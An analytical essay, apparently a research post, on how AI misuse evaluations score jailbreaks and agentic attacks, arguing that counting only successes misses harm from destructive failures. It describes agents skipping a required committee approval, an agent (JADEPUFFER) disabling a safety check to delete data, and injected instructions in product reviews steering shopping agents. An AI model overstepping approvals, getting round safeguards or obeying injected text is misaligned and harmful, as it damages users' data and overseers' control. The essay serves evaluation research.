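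A related virology trial also counted "critical failures", errors serious enough to stop the plan from working. *RSP Evaluations*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports an average of 4.3 for people using that model, 5.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol.

On this measure, a critical failure is good for the public because the attack won't work. An error that would infect the person following the plan counts only if it would also stop the plan. The measure also doesn't record at what stage the attempt would fail. A failure near the end may leave the attacker with something dangerous that he can't handle, while a failure at the start leaves him with nothing.

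A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose a plan has ten stages, dangerous material exists once the sixth is complete, and each stage has the same independent chance e of containing a fatal error. The attacker completes the first six stages with probability (1 − e)^6 and all ten with probability (1 − e)^10. His chance of failing with dangerous material in hand is therefore

(1 − e)^6 − (1 − e)^10

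| Average fatal errors per plan | Fails before the material exists | Fails afterwards | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 1% | Under 1% |
| 2 | 74% | 15% | 11% |
| 1 | 47% | 18% | 35% |
| 0.2 | 11% | 7% | 82% |

As errors become rarer, late failures first become more common and then less common. The chance of success rises throughout, so a falling count of critical failures is still a correct warning. But as the number of errors falls from five to two, the chance of a late failure grows more than the chance of success. Real errors are not spread so evenly. If most of them involve obtaining the pathogen, as the history of Aum Shinrikyo suggests, late failures would be much rarer than in the table.

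### When a chatbot's answer counts as a success

Researchers who test chatbots usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a grader marks as achieving the attacker's goal. The grader may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another model. The grade is usually a judgment of whether the answer is harmful, based only on its text.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on this kind of testing. Sixty-six reported an attack success rate, but only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took their definition from earlier work or left it to the grader.

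Wan and colleagues then ran eight automated graders on the same answers. For one type of attack, they also had a person label all 1,040 answers from two older Llama models. By those labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to one model and 5.0% to the other. The automated graders' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two of them differed on which model was easier to attack.

Part of the disagreement comes from mixing up two questions, whether the model did what the user asked and whether the answer could cause harm. Wan and colleagues' own rule depends on the request. A fake news story counts as a success only if it could plausibly do harm, so an obvious joke fails. For weapons or hacking, an answer that agrees and gives steps towards the goal counts even if the steps wouldn't work. (One model agreed to explain how to make a bomb and then gave a recipe for sauce, which did not count.)

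Under that rule, instructions for a dud and instructions for a bomb that explodes in a stairwell both count as successes. Both would fail a test that required a working device, so neither scoring method distinguishes the harmless error from the dangerous one.

Souly and colleagues designed StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark, to account for "empty" jailbreaks, in which the model stops refusing but gives the attacker nothing of value. The benchmark's grader gives zero for a refusal and otherwise scores how specific and convincing the answer is. This improves on searching for refusal phrases because vague or silly answers get low scores.

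But a wrong answer can be specific and convincing. The table compares how several graders would probably treat detailed, confident weapon instructions that contain a serious error.

| Grader | What it looks for | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase list | No phrase such as "I cannot" | Success |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text that is itself unsafe | Success |
| HarmBench classifier | A clear example of what the user requested | Success, unless the error is obvious |
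| Wan and colleagues' human labels | Steps towards a weapon, working or not | Success |
| StrongREJECT | Specific, convincing detail | High score |

So these graders mostly miss errors and give wrong answers the same mark as correct ones, rather than treating them as harmless. An attack success rate can therefore include many answers that would fail in practice, some of them dangerously.

Chouldechova and colleagues treat this as a measurement error. They cite research showing that some hallucinated answers fool common graders, and suggest that jailbreaks which confuse a model with strings of nonsense may produce more of them. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

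(share of real successes the grader accepts) × α + (share of real failures it accepts) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking a grader's errors separately for each model and each jailbreak, and correcting for them. In their example, two models both have a true success rate of 50%, and the grader is right 80% of the time on each. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%.

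The correction makes sense if the aim is to measure how often attackers get what they want. But if success means a correct answer, it would remove every hallucinated answer from the count, including any that could kill someone. Chouldechova and colleagues' method requires researchers to define success in advance, so they could choose a definition that includes wrong answers likely to hurt someone.

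The grader would then need to know more. Wan and colleagues found that people can apply a written rule only to claims they are able to check. An annotator who programs can judge whether code would run, but may accept an invented fact about an unfamiliar country. Predicting what would happen to someone who followed incorrect instructions is harder than spotting the mistake, and may take an expert in the weapon.

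## Does scoring only success undercount harm?

Capability tests and uplift studies mostly count how often attackers, or people standing in for them, get what they want. The argument that this undercounts harm has four premises:

1. Some attempts at misuse fail and still do harm.
2. That harm is sometimes as great as the harm of a competent attack, or greater.
3. Access to AI changes how often such failures happen.
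4. The scores that developers and governments use for their decisions leave these failures out.

If all four are true, two models can get the same score even though people do much more damage with one of them. Some arithmetic shows when the difference would be large enough to matter.

### Expected harm with failures included

Suppose attackers make n attempts. Each succeeds with probability p and does harm s if it does. Each fails destructively with probability q and then does harm f. The other attempts fail harmlessly and add nothing. The expected harm is

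H = n(p·s + q·f)

In the invented example below, attackers make 100 attempts. Each success does 1 unit of harm and each destructive failure does 2. The model leaves the success rate at 5% but raises the rate of destructive failure from 1% to 10%.

| | Harm from successes | Harm from destructive failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| With the model | 5 | 20 | 25 |

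A study that counted successes would find an uplift of 1.0, meaning no effect, but the harm has more than tripled.

If a success instead does a million units of harm, as a deliberate pandemic might, and f stays at 2, the extra failures raise the total from 5,000,002 to 5,000,020, or less than 0.0004%. Raising the success rate by a thousandth of a percentage point would add 1,000 units, over 50 times as much as all the extra failures. Anyone worried about that kind of attack should track p and can safely ignore q, as long as f is small.

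Someone who counts only successes gets n·p·s. The true total is larger by a factor of

1 + (q/p)(f/s)

In the first example, this factor is 1.4 without the model and 5 with it. If the model had changed neither ratio, the study would still have understated the total harm, but it would have correctly measured how much the model increased the harm per attempt. Failures therefore matter to an uplift study mainly when AI changes how common they are relative to successes, or how bad they are.

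### How harmful a destructive failure is

Several examples show that failed misuse can do harm. VECT and Nitrogen make files unrecoverable, though nobody has shown that AI caused their faults, and the JADEPUFFER agent deleted databases it had apparently not backed up. Using the formula requires averages, which are harder to get than individual examples.

In the earlier example, ransomware victims have $3 million of irreplaceable files. If a working decryptor recovers half of the files' value and 48% of victims pay the median ransom, the average loss is roughly $2.65 million when the ransomware works and $3.37 million when the key is lost and nobody realises before paying. That makes f about 1.27 times s, or about 1.12 times s if only 23% pay. Including the cost of disruption, which is the same either way, would bring both ratios closer to 1.

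So the example's f of 2 was on the high side for this kind of attack, but with f at 1.27, harm still rises from 6.3 to 17.7. Destructive failures only have to be fairly common and do about as much damage as successes for a success count to be misleading.

An average can also hide rare disasters. Suppose 999 botched attacks cost $100,000 each and one spreads out of control and costs $1 billion. The average is about $1.1 million, 11 times the cost of a typical attack. A researcher who looked at a few dozen cases would probably miss the $1 billion attack and estimate f far too low.

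### The cases people hear about

Published cases are a biased sample. When an agent destroys a company's data, somebody notices, and the mistake makes a good story. Cawley (2026), in *Experts warn of the 'first documented case of agentic ransomware'*, picked out the lost data as the notable thing about JADEPUFFER. Malware that crashes on launch is less likely to be reported, because the victim may never notice it and the attacker has no reason to mention it.

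The bias can be very large. Suppose 100 of 10,000 failed attacks are destructive. If half of the destructive failures become public but only one in 1,000 of the harmless ones does, people will hear about 50 destructive failures and about 10 harmless ones. About five in six of the failures they hear about will be destructive, although the true share is 1%.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) had the same problem when they modeled nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They wanted data on both failed and successful attacks, but attackers publish very little, and mostly about their successes. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations.

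Destructive failures also go unreported. A company that paid a ransom and got nothing back may prefer not to tell anyone. The number of known cases is therefore probably too low, while the share of known failures that did damage is probably much too high, so neither figure can be used to estimate q.

### Whether AI makes destructive failures more common

Criminals were releasing faulty malware long before they had AI. To show that AI has changed the rate of destructive failure, researchers would have to compare attackers who use it with similar attackers who don't. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that red-team reports, in which testers describe their attempts to get harmful output from a model, rarely include such a comparison even for successes. Nobody appears to have published one for destructive failures. The Active Site trial had a control group, but its paper gives no count of accidents.

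AI could plausibly change q in either direction. It lets people run attacks they can't check, which should raise q, but better models make fewer mistakes, which should lower it.

The best evidence that skill reduces damage comes from legitimate tasks. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, gave nine models 20 customer-service and IT tasks in a simulated company, repeated each task at least eight times, and compared the company's database before and after every run. Khurdi recorded damage only if the model made an irreversible change that the task did not allow, and treated other failures as safe. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, did damage on 7 of the 20 tasks, while the most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, did damage on one.

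In that one task, the model was supposed to wait for a committee's approval before changing the company's systems. Opus didn't wait in 5 of 32 runs. Model size was a poor guide to behaviour here, since a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters went ahead without approval in 1 of 16 runs, while a Llama model with 70 billion did so in 12 of 16. Khurdi warns that the models also differ in who made them and how, so the results don't prove that greater capability caused the improvement.

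These results are only loosely relevant to crime. Skipping an approval is very different from deleting customer records, and an honest employer rarely asks an agent to encrypt everything it can find. Still, the results make it hard to assume that q will stay the same as models improve, or that it will soon reach zero.

### More attempts

Making attacks easier to attempt can increase the number of destructive failures even if q, the chance that an attempt fails destructively, falls. If q fell to a seventh of its old value and attackers made ten times as many attempts, destructive failures would rise by about 43%.

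A score per attempt doesn't measure whether the model leads to more attacks. In the first example, suppose the model changes neither p nor q, but people attack three times as often because it saves them so much work. Harm triples from 7 to 21, but the success uplift is still 1.0.

Older and weaker models will also stay in use. Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can't take it back, and they can run it without an account that anyone could close. Many will keep using a cheap model that often fails if they can try again. Improvements in the best models may therefore take a long time to reach the average attack, or never reach it.

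It is uncertain how much n will grow, even with prices falling. Murray and colleagues define volume uplift as the number of attacks with AI divided by the number without it, counting both new attackers and extra attempts by existing ones. Their models mostly showed an increase, which was largest in simple phishing and data breaches. But extra attempts per attacker were not the biggest contributor to the change in risk in any of the nine scenarios. The reasons given included a greater chance of getting caught and a lack of infrastructure. These estimates date from 2025 and mostly came from language models playing the part of experts, so they are weak evidence about the agents criminals can use now.

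### What capability thresholds are for

Developers can reply that they never meant their test scores to measure total harm. They use the scores to check whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it needs stronger safeguards.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, explain why this might be sensible. Some industries limit risk directly. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a fault that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Estimates of AI risk are far too unreliable for companies to depend on such a limit. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then model how a capability could lead to harm, and use the result to help set the capability threshold. The company can then rely mainly on testing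 for the capability.

Under this approach, the company accounts for an attack's severity when it sets the threshold. The test only has to determine whether the model has reached that threshold, and a test that also estimated the damage would repeat work that belongs to the earlier step. CSIS makes a similar separation in its picture of ladders and gates, where the height of a gate represents how hard an outcome is to achieve, not how bad it would be.

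The companies' documents broadly follow this order. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI uses threat models to identify risks of severe harm and set measurable thresholds. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* bases its critical capability levels on the main foreseeable paths to severe harm. After the tests, Google DeepMind (2025) makes a broader assessment and explicitly decides whether the risk is acceptable.

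These frameworks are also meant for extreme events. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes them as especially valuable for harm that is severe, large in scale and potentially irreversible. A lost ransomware key is irreversible but rarely large in scale. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. For a model like that, how often it would bungle a small extortion job is a minor question. (The definitions may change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported.)

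This is a good defence of the tests, provided that somebody does consider destructive failures at the later stage. The published risk models mostly don't. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the expected harm of each type of cyberattack as

number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

This is n·p·s, which has no term for failures, and they use the same structure for biological attacks. Murray and colleagues multiply similar factors, but they acknowledge that treating each step of an attack as either a success or a failure misses partial failures, which can raise the victim's recovery costs. They recommend modelling partial failures in future.

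The cyber estimate indirectly includes some harm from failed attacks. Anterola and colleagues adjust their baseline to match an estimate of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime damage, which includes response costs and spending on defence. Part of that money must go on attacks that fail, but the formula attributes the whole total to successful ones. If AI made failures more destructive without changing the number of attempts or successes, the estimate would stay the same.

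This matters more because common, low-value attacks such as phishing, business email fraud and ordinary malware dominate their estimate. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion of harm a year, with about 73% of that coming from these attacks. They stress that the figures are illustrative and that this share reflects their own modelling choices. If the share is roughly right, most of the added harm comes from attacks where s is modest and failures could make a noticeable difference. Failed malware is more likely to make that difference than failed phishing, which probably adds little because a fraudulent email that fools nobody does almost no damage.

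The wording of safety thresholds also affects whether harm from failed attacks counts. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold from September 2025, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which could in principle include such harm. OpenAI's levels describe what a model can do, so harm from failed attacks has no obvious place in them. Anterola and colleagues propose that a model should trigger extra safeguards once evaluators are confident that it sometimes completes The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step test. An agent that wrecked the simulated network on every run but never reached the final step would not trigger those safeguards.

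A related assumption appears in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that these arguments often assume a model probably can't cause harm with a capability it doesn't show in testing. Their main objection is that the testers may not have tried hard enough. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of a certain type of software flaw, but with better supporting software it exploited 71% on the first attempt.

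Botched misuse is a problem for this assumption even when the testers make no mistakes. An agent that can't carry out an extortion scheme may still be able to delete the data. The assumption still technically holds, because deleting data is a different capability from extortion. But almost any agent with an administrator's password can delete data, so nobody would think to set a threshold for it.

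### Failure as protection

Most mistakes by attackers reduce harm. Suppose errors ruin 100 attacks that would have succeeded, and ten of them fail destructively. If a success does 1 unit of harm (s) and a destructive failure does 2 (f), harm falls from 100 to 20. Errors reduce harm on average unless the share of failures that are destructive is greater than s/f, which is 50% in this example and 79% with the ransomware estimate of 1.27. The real share is very unlikely to be so high. Aum Shinrikyo's mistakes with bacteria may have saved thousands of lives, and a method that recorded them mainly as a source of harm would have been misleading.

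Counting failures as harm could also produce perverse results. Suppose a weak model never succeeds but fails destructively in 10% of attempts, while a stronger one succeeds in 15% and never fails destructively. If a destructive failure counts twice as much as a success, then over 100 attempts the weak model scores 20 for harm and the stronger one 15. A regulator who relied on the total would restrict the weak model first, and its developer could then lower the score by making the model more dependable for criminals. And since nearly every agent can break something, a test for damage might flag them all.

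The first part of this objection is correct, but it compares a botched attack with a competent one. Anyone deciding whether to release a model has to compare the harm that would occur with the model to the harm that would occur without it. The model's errors reduce the harm if the attacker would have succeeded anyway, but if he would never have tried, every destructive failure is additional harm. A hundred beginners who each make one attempt with the weak model will do 20 units of damage that would not otherwise have happened, although none succeeds.

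Scoring a failure as zero also overstates how much harm errors prevent. In the example of the 100 ruined attacks, the errors prevented 80 units of harm, but counting only successes would put the figure at 100.

The weak model ranks as more dangerous here because, for attacks that do this much harm, it does more harm per attempt. But if a success did a million units of harm instead, the stronger model would score 15 million and the weak one would still score 20. Taking severity into account therefore keeps clumsy models from looking catastrophic.

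The point about incentives is harder to answer. Whenever f is greater than s, a developer scored on a single total does better by turning destructive failures into profitable crimes that cause less damage. Reporting p and q separately would at least make that trade visible.

### When greater competence lowers harm

A better model lowers the harm per attempt if the fall in q, multiplied by f, is larger than the rise in p, multiplied by s. Suppose the success rate (p) doubles from 5% to 10% while the rate of destructive failures (q) drops from 10% to 1%. If each success does 1 unit of harm (s) and each destructive failure does 2 (f), harm over 100 attempts falls from 25 to 12. Someone counting only successes would measure an uplift of 2.0 and could conclude that the danger had doubled.

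Competence doesn't always have this effect, which depends on the errors a model learns to fix first. In the earlier example, the agent quickly repaired the errors that stopped it. Its successes rose from 24 to 74 per 100 attempts, and its destructive failures rose from 6 to 19. With the same values for s and f, harm rises from 36 to 112.

The attacker's plans matter as well. Someone who wants one particular thing and keeps trying until he gets it causes q/p destructive failures on average, where q is the destructive failure rate and p is the success rate. If a success does 1 unit of harm and a destructive failure does 2, then a success rate of 5% and a destructive failure rate of 10% lead to two destructive failures and a total harm of 5. If the success rate rises to 50% and the destructive failure rate stays the same, he causes only 0.2 destructive failures, and the total falls to 1.4. For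 an attacker like this, a more competent model is less harmful even if each attempt is just as likely to fail destructively.

Ransomware gangs don't usually stop after one success, because the ransom pays for more attacks. In the example where harm per 100 attempts fell from 25 to 12, the reduction disappears once attackers make slightly more than twice as many attempts, and a better success rate would give them a good reason to.

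### Which attacks the argument fits

The argument that scoring only success undercounts harm is strongest for ransomware and other attacks in which criminals damage data to make money, particularly when they let an AI agent delete things unsupervised. In these attacks, a failure can harm the victim about as much as a success, so both matter. The argument is weaker for espionage and theft, where a password the AI made up mostly wastes the attacker's time, though a careless thief can still damage a system while breaking in. It mostly fails for phishing, because hardly any unsuccessful attempts do damage.

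Failed attacks with explosives or ordinary poisons can kill bystanders, but they usually do much less harm than the planned attack would have. When success would be catastrophic and the harm from failure would be small, the success rate is the right thing to measure.

Contagious pathogens are an exception, because an accidental release could be nearly as bad as a deliberate one. In the simple outbreak model described earlier, the expected harm of an accident was about 80% of a deliberate attack's. If such accidents were as common as successful attacks, the total expected harm would be 1.8 times the estimate from counting only successes. But the accidents may be much rarer than that.

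The least known quantity is q, the chance that an attempt fails destructively, and AI's effect on q is especially uncertain. Evaluators can measure p in simulations, and surveys of victims give a rough idea of s and f for ransomware, but there is almost no data on q. With a success rate of 5% and f at 1.27 times s, counting only successes would miss about 2% of the harm if q were 0.1%, and more than 80% if q were 20%.

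## How scoring could change

To estimate q, the chance that an attempt fails destructively, evaluators would have to record what an agent breaks as well as what it achieves. Several benchmarks from 2026 already do this, mostly for agents doing legitimate tasks.

### Benchmarks that separate success from damage

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes that the user's request permits. After a run, a program replays the agent's changes on a copy of the starting data and checks separately whether the agent met the goal and whether it did any collateral damage, meaning changes outside the permitted list. In one task, the agent has to answer a client's complaint. Four of the eleven models tested sent the reply and then commented on a related internal ticket without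 being asked.

Each model tried each task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. Of these, 337 (15.2%) caused collateral damage. Of the damaging runs, 252 met the goal, which is 12.8% of all runs that met it. The other 85, or 3.8% of all runs, failed.

That share is small mainly because so few runs failed. In 45 of the tasks, the request was deliberately ambiguous, and the agent was supposed to ask a question before changing anything. Those tasks had no goal to miss, so all 239 failures came from the other 156 tasks. In that group, 36% of the failed runs did damage, compared with 4% of the successful ones. Part of the difference arises because some mistakes, such as replying to the wrong email, both fail the task and do damage. Even so, the 85 failures that did damage get the same success score of zero as the 154 that did none.

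The 36% is not an estimate of q for crime, because the simulated users were honest and SABench doesn't measure severity. A stray comment on a ticket counts as much as a message to the wrong customer. Counting only changes visible outside the organisation lowers the overall damage rate from 15.2% to 7.6%.

In *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026), agents reconfigure a simulated network of about 25 devices that already carries other customers' services, and software checks those services after every run. The paper gives each run one of four labels. A clean success completes the task without breaking anything, a dangerous success completes it but breaks something, a clean failure does neither, and a destructive failure breaks something without completing the task.

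In a small pilot by Bracciale and colleagues, no run damaged anything, even though an agent typing raw commands failed one difficult task in all six attempts. The researchers explain that the agents gave up instead of harming other customers, and that the network keeps customers' traffic apart anyway. The JADEPUFFER agent, by contrast, switched off a safety check that had blocked one of its deletions.

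*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests two web-browsing AI agents that shop online for a customer. An attacker hides instructions in a product review for the agent to follow. The benchmark records separately whether the attack succeeded and whether it disrupted the customer's task. One attack tries to make the agent place three separate orders for something the customer wants once. If the agent places two, the attack fails, but the customer still pays for an extra item.

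In one experiment, the hidden instructions asked for something very different from the customer's task. With one agent, the attack succeeded in 5.6% of runs but disrupted the customer's shopping in 27.8%, so at least 22% of runs were failed attacks that still caused disruption. But a run also counts as disrupted if the agent stops without buying anything. Wang and colleagues describe this agent as doing almost nothing in many of these runs, so most of those customers may have lost only time.

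A student project at Stanford comes closest to hacking. In *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, Ho asked four models to look for weaknesses in two simulated systems, as a hired security tester would. Claude Haiku found eight of the ten known weaknesses in a water-treatment plant, and no other model found more than two. But during Haiku's test, the plant passed only 17% of the regular checks that it was working properly, compared with 100% during the other models' tests.

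On a business website, GPT-5.1 Mini found the most weaknesses without interrupting the service, but it pulled up personal records 21,619 times, counting repeats. A score based only on keeping systems running would not have included that harm. Each model tried each system only once, so Ho rightly warns against treating the results as a ranking.

### Adapting the method to attacks

SABench's method needs changing before evaluators can use it to assess misuse. The victim of an attack has authorised nothing, so every change the agent makes falls outside the permitted list. An agent that leaves one entry in a log would count as doing collateral damage, just like an agent that deletes every database.

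Evaluators would first have to define the attacker's goal precisely. For extortion, the goal has to include a working decryptor, or a program like Sicarii will count as a success. Evaluators could also run an error-free scripted attack on the same network and compare the damage from every botched run with the damage from that competent one.

They would then record the state of the whole network before and after each run, including machines that belong to outsiders. Taking the second record too early would miss delayed damage, so evaluators could first leave the network running for a few simulated days. VolkLocker, for example, waits 48 hours by default before it deletes a victim's folders, and a worm can keep spreading long after the agent that released it has stopped.

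To find out what is permanently lost, someone has to try to restore it. They could try first with only the victim's backups, then with the keys and session logs the attacker kept, and then with a recovery specialist's tools. The results could go on a scale like this one.

| Level | State of the data after the attack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | The target rejects an invented password |
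| 1 | The victim can restore it alone | Locked files with good backups |
| 2 | Only the attacker's key can restore it | Working ransomware, no backups |
| 3 | A specialist can recover part of it | A large database damaged by VECT |
| 4 | Nobody can restore it | Files locked by Nitrogen on an ESXi server, no backups |

Evaluators need a separate measure of how far harm spreads through a system. In *HARP*, Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026) simulate a financial service run by seven cooperating AI agents and corrupt part of it. They measure spread by dividing the harm across the whole system by the harm at the point of attack. This ratio is useful only alongside the total harm. An attack that does 1 unit of harm where it starts and 10 overall has a ratio of 10. One that does 100 units where it starts and 300 overall has a ratio of only 3, but it does 30 times as much harm. In their tests,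 corrupting a single agent produced the highest ratio, while attacks that were delayed or persisted in memory did the most harm.

Evaluators should also score losses to third parties separately from the target's losses, much as Wang and colleagues distinguish the harm each attack does to customers, sellers and the shopping platform.

### Ten runs scored twice

In this invented example, two models each make five attempts to extort money from a company on a test network. To succeed, a model must lock the company's order database and keep a key that restores it. The company has no backups, and its network connects to a supplier's.

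The evaluators decide in advance how many points to assign to each kind of harm. Taking a database out of use counts as 2 points of harm to its owner, a ransom as 3, and the permanent loss of a database as 10. They assume that the company pays any ransom the agent demands.

| Run | Model | What happens | Outcome | Company's loss | Supplier's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Locks the database, keeps the key | Success | 5 | 0 |
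| 2 | A | Locks the database, keeps the key | Success | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | A | Locks the database, keeps the key | Success | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | A | Cannot log in | Harmless failure | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | A | Loses track of the task and stops | Harmless failure | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | B | Locks the database, keeps the key | Success | 5 | 0 |
| 7 | B | Never finds the database | Harmless failure | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | B | Writes code that does not run | Harmless failure | 0 | 0 |
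| 9 | B | Locks the database, loses the key | Destructive failure | 15 | 0 |
| 10 | B | Deletes the company's database and the supplier's, demands nothing | Destructive failure | 12 | 12 |

Model A succeeds in 60% of its runs and Model B in 20%, so scoring by success ranks A as more dangerous. But A's runs cause 15 points of harm in total and B's cause 44, so scoring by harm ranks B as more dangerous.

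The size of the gap depends on the assumption that the company pays. A company that never pays loses its database even when the attack works, so a successful attack scores 12 points instead of 5. The totals are then 36 for A and 48 for B, and the supplier's loss accounts for the entire difference.

The second ranking is also per attempt. When a company pays, A does 3 points of harm per run and B does 8.8. A would do more harm overall if criminals used it about three times as often as B, which they might well do because A works better.

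Five runs per model are too few to draw conclusions about real models. Model A had no destructive failures, but its true rate could still be as high as 45%.

### Accidents in human studies

Uplift studies could also record hazardous errors, both in the group with the model and in the group without it. In a biology trial, these would include spills, contaminated skin or clothing, skipped safety steps and waste in the wrong container. Because the materials are harmless, nearly all of these errors would be near misses, meaning they could have hurt somebody if the material had been dangerous. Researchers could add a dye that glows under ultraviolet light to show where the material went. The observers who record the errors shouldn't know which group a participant belongs to, just as the staff who assessed the results in the Active Site trial didn't.

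The researchers would also need to record how much work each person did. Someone who gets further in a task handles more material and has more chances to spill it. If people with a model had 20% more spills but worked 50% more hours in the laboratory, their hourly spill rate would be 20% lower. Researchers would need the rate to judge the quality of the model's advice and the total number of spills to estimate harm.

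Rare accidents take large studies to detect. If an accident has probability r in each attempt, the chance of seeing none in n attempts is (1 − r)^n, which drops to about 5% when n reaches 3/r. So if there are no accidents in n attempts, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Bracciale and colleagues use this "rule of three" to plan their tests. Showing that an agent does damage in fewer than 1% of runs takes about 300 runs without any damage. For a telecoms network, they suggest an acceptable rate of about one in 100,000, which would take 300,000 damage-free runs to show.

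In the Active Site trial, 77 people had access to models. Even if none of them had caused an accident, the true accident rate could have been nearly 4%.

Comparing two groups takes more people still. Let a be the share of people who make a hazardous error without the model and b the share with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

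7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (b − a)²

| Share making the error without the model | With the model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 20% | 40% | 80 |

A trial the size of Active Site's could therefore detect a doubling only for errors that about a fifth of people make anyway. This is a good reason to count near misses, which are much more common than injuries. They are an imperfect substitute, because a model might prevent many small spills and still give one piece of advice that would kill somebody. Researchers could also get more data by counting errors in each of the 39 sessions, but a clumsy participant tends to be clumsy in every session, so 39 sessions with one person provide less information than single sessions with 39 people.

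Software tests can reach these numbers much more easily. A full run of Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones costs roughly $85, so 300 runs would cost about $25,500. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, 300 runs would cost less than $400.

### Harm in the score or in a separate model

Evaluators could also leave harm out of the test score and estimate it afterwards with a quantitative risk model. In July 2026, for example, Anterola and colleagues used such a model to estimate added harm of $67.9 billion a year.

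They divide attackers into five tiers, from unskilled criminals to nation-states, and cybercrime into ten types of attack. For each type, they estimate the yearly harm with and without AI, then add up the differences. In their main calculation, AI increases the number of attacks and, for the lower tiers, the chance of success, but the harm per successful attack stays the same.

The estimate could easily include destructive failures if we knew how common they were. About $18.25 billion of the total comes from attacks other than phishing, business email fraud and ordinary malware. If these attacks produce one destructive failure for every five successes, with or without AI, and each failure does half as much harm as a success, then counting failures raises the added harm from these attacks by 10%, or about $1.8 billion a year. That is more than the $1 billion reference point that Anterola and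 colleagues take from California's AI safety law.

But unless destructive failures turn out to be common, leaving them out is a much smaller source of error than other uncertainties in the estimate. The estimate starts from the yearly cost of cybercrime, which could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. All the results scale with that figure, so the total could be anywhere from about $14 billion to $136 billion before counting failures. Anterola and colleagues also leave out AI's benefits to defenders. If those offset 75% of the added harm from the common, low-value attacks, the central estimate falls to about $30.7 billion.

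Anterola and colleagues also describe a better structure for a future version, in which the model lists every way an attack could end and computes

expected harm = sum of (probability of each ending × harm of that ending)

They want this because one crime often leads to another, as when stolen passwords make a ransomware attack possible. A destructive failure could also be one of the endings, so the same change would let the scoring account for it.

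GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* already puts more weight on damage, estimating how many people could build a data-damaging worm, how many would be willing to, and how much damage would result. In a 2025 survey, cybersecurity experts and forecasters estimated the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled under a scenario in which AI that let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite exploits was widely available. Because the question was about damage, a worm that escaped its author's control would count whether or not it achieved the author's goal.

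A test can show how often an agent loses a key, but the harm this causes depends on the victim's backups and willingness to pay. In the ten-run example, changing the assumption about payment raised Model A's total from 15 to 36, although the agent's actions were the same. It therefore makes sense for evaluators to publish how often each outcome occurred, what nobody could restore and how many machines were affected, and for risk modellers to estimate the resulting harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that risks should be on comparable scales but need not be reduced to a single number.

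This would also suit what experts can estimate. When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity specialists about AI's effect on ransomware, their answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than for probabilities. Tests could directly measure q, which is a probability, but experts would probably disagree for a long time about f, the quantity of harm from a destructive failure.

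Risk modellers would have to change their models to include the new data, though. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out the method behind Murray and colleagues' estimates, counts damage only from successful attacks. Unless the models changed, the estimates that governments and companies use would still omit the harm from destructive failures, even if evaluators reported them.

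### What the new scores would cost

People disagree about severity. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, showed people two plans for repairing damage that an agent had done to a computer and asked which was better. On 130 pairs of plans that two people judged independently, agreement was 0.15, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. People could also disagree about the order of the levels on the recovery scale above. A victim who would never pay a ransom would prefer level 3, where a specialist can save some of the data, to level 2, where only the attacker can help.

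Annotators agree more when the questions are narrower. When SABench's annotators judged whether the user had authorised a particular change, their agreement was 0.63 on a similar measure, although no clear majority emerged for 28 of the 106 changes. Whether a database still opens, or whether a key restores it, is even less open to dispute. But combining such facts into a single number gives people room to disagree again. Ho chose the weights in his risk-management formula by hand, and models with no recorded data exposure or unsafe change scored only 0.69 out of a possible 1.

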